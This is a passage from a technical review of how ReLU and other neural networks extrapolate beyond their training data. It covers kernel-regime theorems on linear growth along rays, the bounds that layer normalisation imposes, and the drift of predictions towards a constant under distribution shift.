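Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, use this redundancy to reduce the number of regions while largely preserving accuracy. They remove neurons that are almost always inactive and merge neurons that are active on nearly the same inputs. In a chemical engineering problem with three such networks, this cut computing time by 40 to 50 percent, and the solutions stayed within 1 percent of the originals.

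High counts therefore do not contradict the theorems that predict few kinks. Those theorems describe limits, such as vanishing initial weights. Safran and colleagues' bound on the number of regions applies in the limit of infinite training time. Before the limit, neurons that have nearly aligned still have kinks in slightly different places. Neurons that never grew also produce kinks. If the initial weights are of size 0.001, such a neuron changes the slope by only about a millionth, but an exact count gives its kink the same weight as any other.

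The experiments of Gamba and colleagues do not show that trained networks are close to functions with few kinks, because a gently curved function can have about the same absolute deviation as one with a sharp bend. Between x = 0 and x = 3, the deviation is 2.25 for the one-kink function and 2.2 for the natural cubic spline. Telling them apart requires measuring the size and location of each slope change. This is straightforward with one input but harder for the image classifiers in these experiments, which have thousands.

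## Predictions outside the training data

Two fits that nearly agree between the training points can differ greatly beyond them. The table shows four fits to the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), extended to x = 10. The last row gives the solution for an infinitely wide network in the NTK parametrisation, with standard normal initial weights and an initial function of zero.

| Fit | Prediction at 1.5 | Slope beyond x = 3 | Prediction at 10 |
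|---|---|---|---|
| 2(x − 1.5)₊ | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Linear spline | 0.5 | 2 | 17 |
| Natural cubic spline | 0.35 | 2.2 | 18.4 |
| Kernel fit | 0.47 | 1.18, falling to 1.16 | 11.2 |

The kernel fit stays close to the linear spline up to x = 3, where its slope is 2.00. Just beyond x = 3 the slope drops to 1.18, because the kernel's norm penalises slope and no label there requires a steeper one. By contrast, the one-kink function and the linear spline disagree at x = 1.5 but coincide from x = 2 onwards.

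A finite ReLU network has finitely many kinks along any ray, so its output eventually becomes linear, but the number of linear regions does not determine where the last kink lies or what slope follows it. For example, 2(x − 1.5)₊ − 7(x − 1000)₊ also fits the four points, but it starts to fall at x = 1000. An infinitely wide network may not have a last kink.

Xu and colleagues also note that none of the four papers they cite for "simple" piecewise-linear predictions explicitly studies extrapolation, and that some treat only one-dimensional inputs. Hanin's later result does apply to extrapolation. It shows that the smallest-weight fits with a free linear term all continue the outer segments of the linear spline, which gives 17 at x = 10. However, it does not describe the kernel regime, which Xu and colleagues' theorems assume.

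### Linear along every ray

Their first theorem concerns a two-layer ReLU network with any number of inputs, trained with the squared loss in the kernel regime. Choose a direction v of length 1 and follow the ray of points tv as t grows. There is a number β_v such that, for every h > 0,

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β_v as t → ∞

and the difference from β_v is at most of order 1/t. The limiting slope depends on the training data and on the direction, so it can differ between v and −v.

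The theorem needs a limit because the network has biases. Without them, a ReLU network is exactly linear along every ray from the origin, because doubling its input doubles its output. Biases have little effect far from the origin, so a network with biases should behave almost the same way there.

In the proof, each feature of the kernel corresponds to a random vector w, which combines a neuron's initial input weights and bias. The feature is nonzero only where w · (x, 1) ≥ 0. Training only reweights these features, so the function is linear on any stretch of the ray where no neuron switches on or off.

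At the point tv, the extended input (tv, 1) has the same direction as (v, 1/t), which approaches (v, 0) as t grows. The angle between (tv, 1) and (v, 0) is arctan(1/t), and the share of neurons that are active for only one of them is this angle divided by π. This share is 3.2 percent at t = 10 and 0.32 percent at t = 100. Between t and t + h, a share of order h/(t(t + h)) of the neurons switch on or off. Their features have size of order t, so they change the average slope over this interval by at most order 1/(t + h).

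For the four points, the gap in slope shrinks like 1/t², which is faster than this bound. The slope drops from 2.00 to 1.18 at the edge of the data, and after that it changes by only about 0.015 in total.

### When a linear target carries over

If the trained function becomes linear along rays, it can only match targets that do the same. Xu and colleagues prove that the trained network equals a linear target g(x) = β · x everywhere if the training set contains d perpendicular inputs and their negatives, where d is the input dimension.

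To see why, suppose every neuron contributes the function 2β · x wherever it is active. Each input activates half the neurons, so the average is β · x. The proof shows that this solution has the smallest norm of all exact fits. In a smallest-norm solution, each neuron's contribution comes from a weighted sum of the training inputs at which it is active. If w turns so that the neuron switches off at xᵢ, the neuron switches on at −xᵢ. Giving −xᵢ the opposite weight leaves the sum unchanged, so the same weights on the training inputs work for every neuron.

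A second theorem uses random examples instead of carefully chosen ones. The support of the training distribution must contain a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, as a cube around the origin does. As the number of examples grows, the sample contains 2d points that are closer and closer to a suitable set of examples, and the trained function converges to the target.

Both proofs depend on the features having no biases. With biases, the extended inputs (x, 1) and (−x, 1) are not opposite vectors, so the argument about switching neurons fails. For example, if the target is y = x, the training points are −1 and 1, and the kernel is the one with biases from the table, the trained function passes through both points. But its slope far from the data approaches only 0.59, and it predicts 6.4 at x = 10. Filling the interval [−1, 1] with training points raises the limiting slope only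 to 0.60. The error is smaller if the data extend further, because the biases then matter less. The limiting slope is 0.92 for data that fill [−5, 5] and 0.96 for [−10, 10].

The need for data in all directions is easiest to see in a network with one input and no biases. If all training inputs are positive, neurons with negative input weights are never active on the data, so they never change. At negative inputs the network keeps its initial predictions, even if the target is a straight line through the origin. Linear regression through the origin would recover the line from a single example. Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations can do similar harm. For example, if photographs show camels only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing from the training data.

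### What the experiments cover

The theorems assume two layers, infinite width and infinitesimal steps. Xu and colleagues tested the linear behaviour in ordinary networks with two or four layers and 64, 128 or 512 neurons per layer. They used both SGD and Adam, several learning rates and batch sizes, and either PyTorch's default initialisation or one from NTK theory. The targets were quadratic functions, sums of cosines, sums of square roots and the L1 norm (the sum of the inputs' absolute values). The functions had one, two or eight inputs, and the 20,000 training examples came from a cube or a sphere around the origin.

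For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, the researchers chose 5,000 random directions. Along each direction, they recorded about 100 predictions, starting at the edge of the training region and extending ten times its radius beyond it. They then fitted a straight line to these predictions and computed R², the share of their variance that the line explains. According to the main text, R² was always above 0.99, but the appendix is more exact and reports that this was true in over 96 percent of cases.

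Over the same range, from 1 to 11 times the radius, a linear fit has an R² of 0.956 for x² and 0.982 for √x. The trained functions were therefore straighter than either of these targets, though the threshold of 0.99 still allows a slight bend.

In these tests, the theorem's conclusion also held at finite width, with four layers and with ordinary optimisers. The conclusion is unlikely to depend on the kernel regime, since the neurons probably moved substantially in some of these settings. But Xu and colleagues did not measure how far the neurons moved, so the tests do not distinguish kernel training from feature learning.

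As expected, the networks did not extrapolate the quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. The L1 norm is linear along every ray from the origin, and networks with some settings extrapolated it correctly. Networks with other settings failed even in the one-input case, |x|.

Xu and colleagues trained networks on linear targets, using 10,000 examples with one, two or 32 inputs. They drew the training data from cubes or spheres of radius 5 or 10 and tested out to 20 or 50. The networks extrapolated well when the training data covered all directions. Errors were much larger when the first input was always 0.1, or when some of the inputs were always positive or always negative. They also solved the kernel equations exactly for 100 random sets of 2d suitable points. The test error was zero up to rounding, although they note that this requires the settings of one particular kernel implementation.

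Xu and colleagues also apply the theory to graph neural networks, which use MLPs to combine information from neighbouring nodes of a graph. A standard method for finding shortest paths repeatedly takes the minimum, over a node's neighbours, of the neighbour's distance plus the length of the connecting edge. If the architecture computes the minimum itself, the MLP only has to learn a sum, which is linear. If the architecture adds up the neighbours' contributions, the MLP has to approximate a minimum, and the approximation fails outside the training range. They trained networks on graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths from 1 to 5. Networks with a built-in minimum still predicted well on graphs with 50 to 70 nodes and edge lengths up to 10, while networks with sums did not.

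### A bend around the origin

Xu and colleagues keep the training data in place and move the test point away. In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kim (2025) instead moves all the training inputs infinitely far in one direction and evaluates the network near the origin. The two limits differ because the kernel depends on where the origin is. According to Kim's theorem, the trained function becomes quadratic near the origin. Kim reports no experiments in the main text.

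The case of one input can be solved exactly, and it supports only part of this. Suppose there is a single training point at x = −t with label t, as if the target were y = −x. As t grows, the second derivative of the kernel fit approaches

f″(x) = (2/π)/(1 + x²)²

This is 0.64 at x = 0 but only 0.16 at x = 1, so the function is approximately quadratic only very close to the origin, and its fourth derivative there is not zero. Over a wider range it is a rounded corner, with slope −1 on the left and slope 0 on the right. The bend is at the origin because standard normal weights and biases place most kinks near zero. The function is consistent with the theorem of Xu and colleagues because it is nearly linear again when x is far from zero on either side.

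### Deeper networks and layer normalisation

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) extends the kernel analysis to fully connected networks of any depth. It proves that for any such network without normalisation layers, there is a finite training set for which the average prediction over random initial weights is unbounded. The training inputs used in the proof all lie within 90 degrees of one another. For ReLU networks, the average prediction grows linearly along a ray, as in the two-layer theorem.

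Layer normalisation changes this by subtracting the mean of a layer's values from each value and dividing the result by their standard deviation. When an input moves out along a ray, the values in a layer grow roughly in proportion, and the division cancels the growth. Ziomek and colleagues prove that a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps K(x, x) below a constant C for every input x.

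This makes the average prediction bounded for any training set. The bound they print contains the square root of the largest label, which cannot be right, because doubling every label doubles the average prediction. A standard kernel argument gives a correct version. The size of a prediction is at most the function's norm times √K(x, x), and the squared norm is at most N·max|yⱼ|²/λ_min for N training points, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Hence

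|f(x)| ≤ max|yⱼ| √(NC/λ_min)

Closely spaced training points make λ_min small, so the bound can be very loose.

Normalisation alone does not guarantee a bound. Ziomek and colleagues also show that the parameters of a network with layer normalisation can be chosen so that it fits the training data perfectly but gives arbitrarily large predictions elsewhere. The guarantee therefore depends on which perfect fit training produces.

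Experiments tested the theory on networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. On sine, linear and quadratic targets with one input, the predictions of networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those of networks with at least one normalisation layer soon levelled off. A larger test used measurements of 45,730 proteins to predict how far a structure deviates from a reference. The training set contained proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. On proteins of similar size, R² was 0.58 without normalisation and about 0.60 with it. On larger proteins, R² was 0.31 without normalisation and 0.50 with it.

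Levelling off is a mistake when the target is a straight line, so a bounded prediction is not always better. Ziomek and colleagues do not claim that layer normalisation solves extrapolation in general.

### Smooth activations

Neither the theorem of Xu and colleagues nor the unboundedness theorem of Ziomek and colleagues covers the smooth activation GELU. A GELU neuron approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other, so one might expect a GELU network to grow on only one side. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exactness at Inference* by training networks with one hidden layer of 64 neurons on y = x² between −3 and 3.

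The GELU network's predictions grew on both sides. It had 34 neurons with positive input weights, which determined its slope of 5.50 far to the right, and 30 with negative input weights, which determined its slope of −5.93 far to the left. At x = 200 and x = −200 it predicted about 1,100 and 1,180, although the target is 40,000 at both. Rocha and colleagues repeated the test with 15 networks of 4 to 128 neurons, and the predictions of 14 grew on both sides. The other network had only positive input weights, so its prediction returned to a constant on the left.

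The ReLU network also continued in straight lines. The tangent to the target at x = 3 is 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the target is 36. A network with sigmoid neurons, which level off on both sides, approached about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. All three networks fitted the training range almost perfectly, but the activation determined how each one failed outside it.

As a positive control, Rocha and colleagues use |x|, which a ReLU network can represent exactly. They argue that extrapolation succeeds if the network can represent the target and the training range contains all of the target's kinks. These conditions help but are not sufficient, because training can still produce the wrong continuation when both hold. Some of Xu and colleagues' networks failed to extrapolate |x|. When the data fill [−1, 1], the kernel with biases continues y = x with a slope of 0.60 instead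 of 1, although a ReLU network can represent y = x exactly.

### Predictions that drift to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report what looks like the opposite of linear growth. As test inputs become less like the training data, predictions often move towards the best constant, which is the prediction that would minimise the average training loss if the network ignored its input. For the squared loss, this constant is the mean label, and for classification with cross-entropy, it is the share of each class in the training data. In the four-point example, the mean label is 1, whereas the fits in the first table predict between 11 and 18 at x = 10.

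Kang and colleagues studied eight shifts in the data, including blurred or noisy images, sketches in place of photographs, and product reviews by different users. They used convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text, with three losses: cross-entropy, squared loss, and a loss for networks that predict both a mean and a standard deviation. They measured each shift by how easily a separate classifier could tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily it could, the closer the networks' predictions generally were to the best constant prediction. The text experiment used only reviews that the network had misclassified, which may exaggerate the effect because a network is often less confident when it is wrong.

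They attribute the drift to features shrinking inside the network. After training, each weight matrix responds mainly to a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie largely along them. The features of unfamiliar inputs align less with these directions, so those features shrink from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. In the networks they examined, the output from the biases alone was close to the best constant prediction.

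This is compatible with linear growth mainly because the inputs shift in different ways. Xu and colleagues make the input larger without changing its direction. Blurring an image or replacing a photograph with a sketch changes the pattern but keeps the pixel values within a fixed range. The theory of Kang and colleagues likewise assumes inputs of length at most 1. It covers deep ReLU networks without hidden biases. In these networks, multiplying an input by ten multiplies the signal reaching the output by ten, however weak that signal was. The same network can therefore give small outputs for unfamiliar patterns and growing outputs along a ray.

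Rocha and colleagues also point to the loss and the architecture. Cross-entropy networks turn their outputs into probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. This limit does not explain the drift, because outputs that grow linearly at different rates push one probability towards 1, far from the class shares. The drift also appears with the squared loss, where nothing limits the output. Layer normalisation, which the transformer uses, does limit growth, but Kang and colleagues found the same pattern of shrinking features in networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation and with neither. After training, batch normalisation normally applies a fixed linear rescaling and shift, so it would not prevent growth along a ray.

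The number of input dimensions probably matters as well. Ziomek and colleagues' analysis suggests that in very high dimensions, where most inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, the ReLU kernel is roughly constant for inputs that are not too large. A network can therefore give nearly constant predictions for unfamiliar images at a distance from the training data where a network with a one-dimensional input would already follow a steep line.

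The drift has exceptions that depend on the details of the shift. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the best constant. Adding impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, enlarged the features and moved the predictions away from that constant, towards higher ages. They suggest that the network may have treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. Small changes to images of digits, chosen to mislead a classifier, also enlarged the features and moved the predictions away from the best constant.
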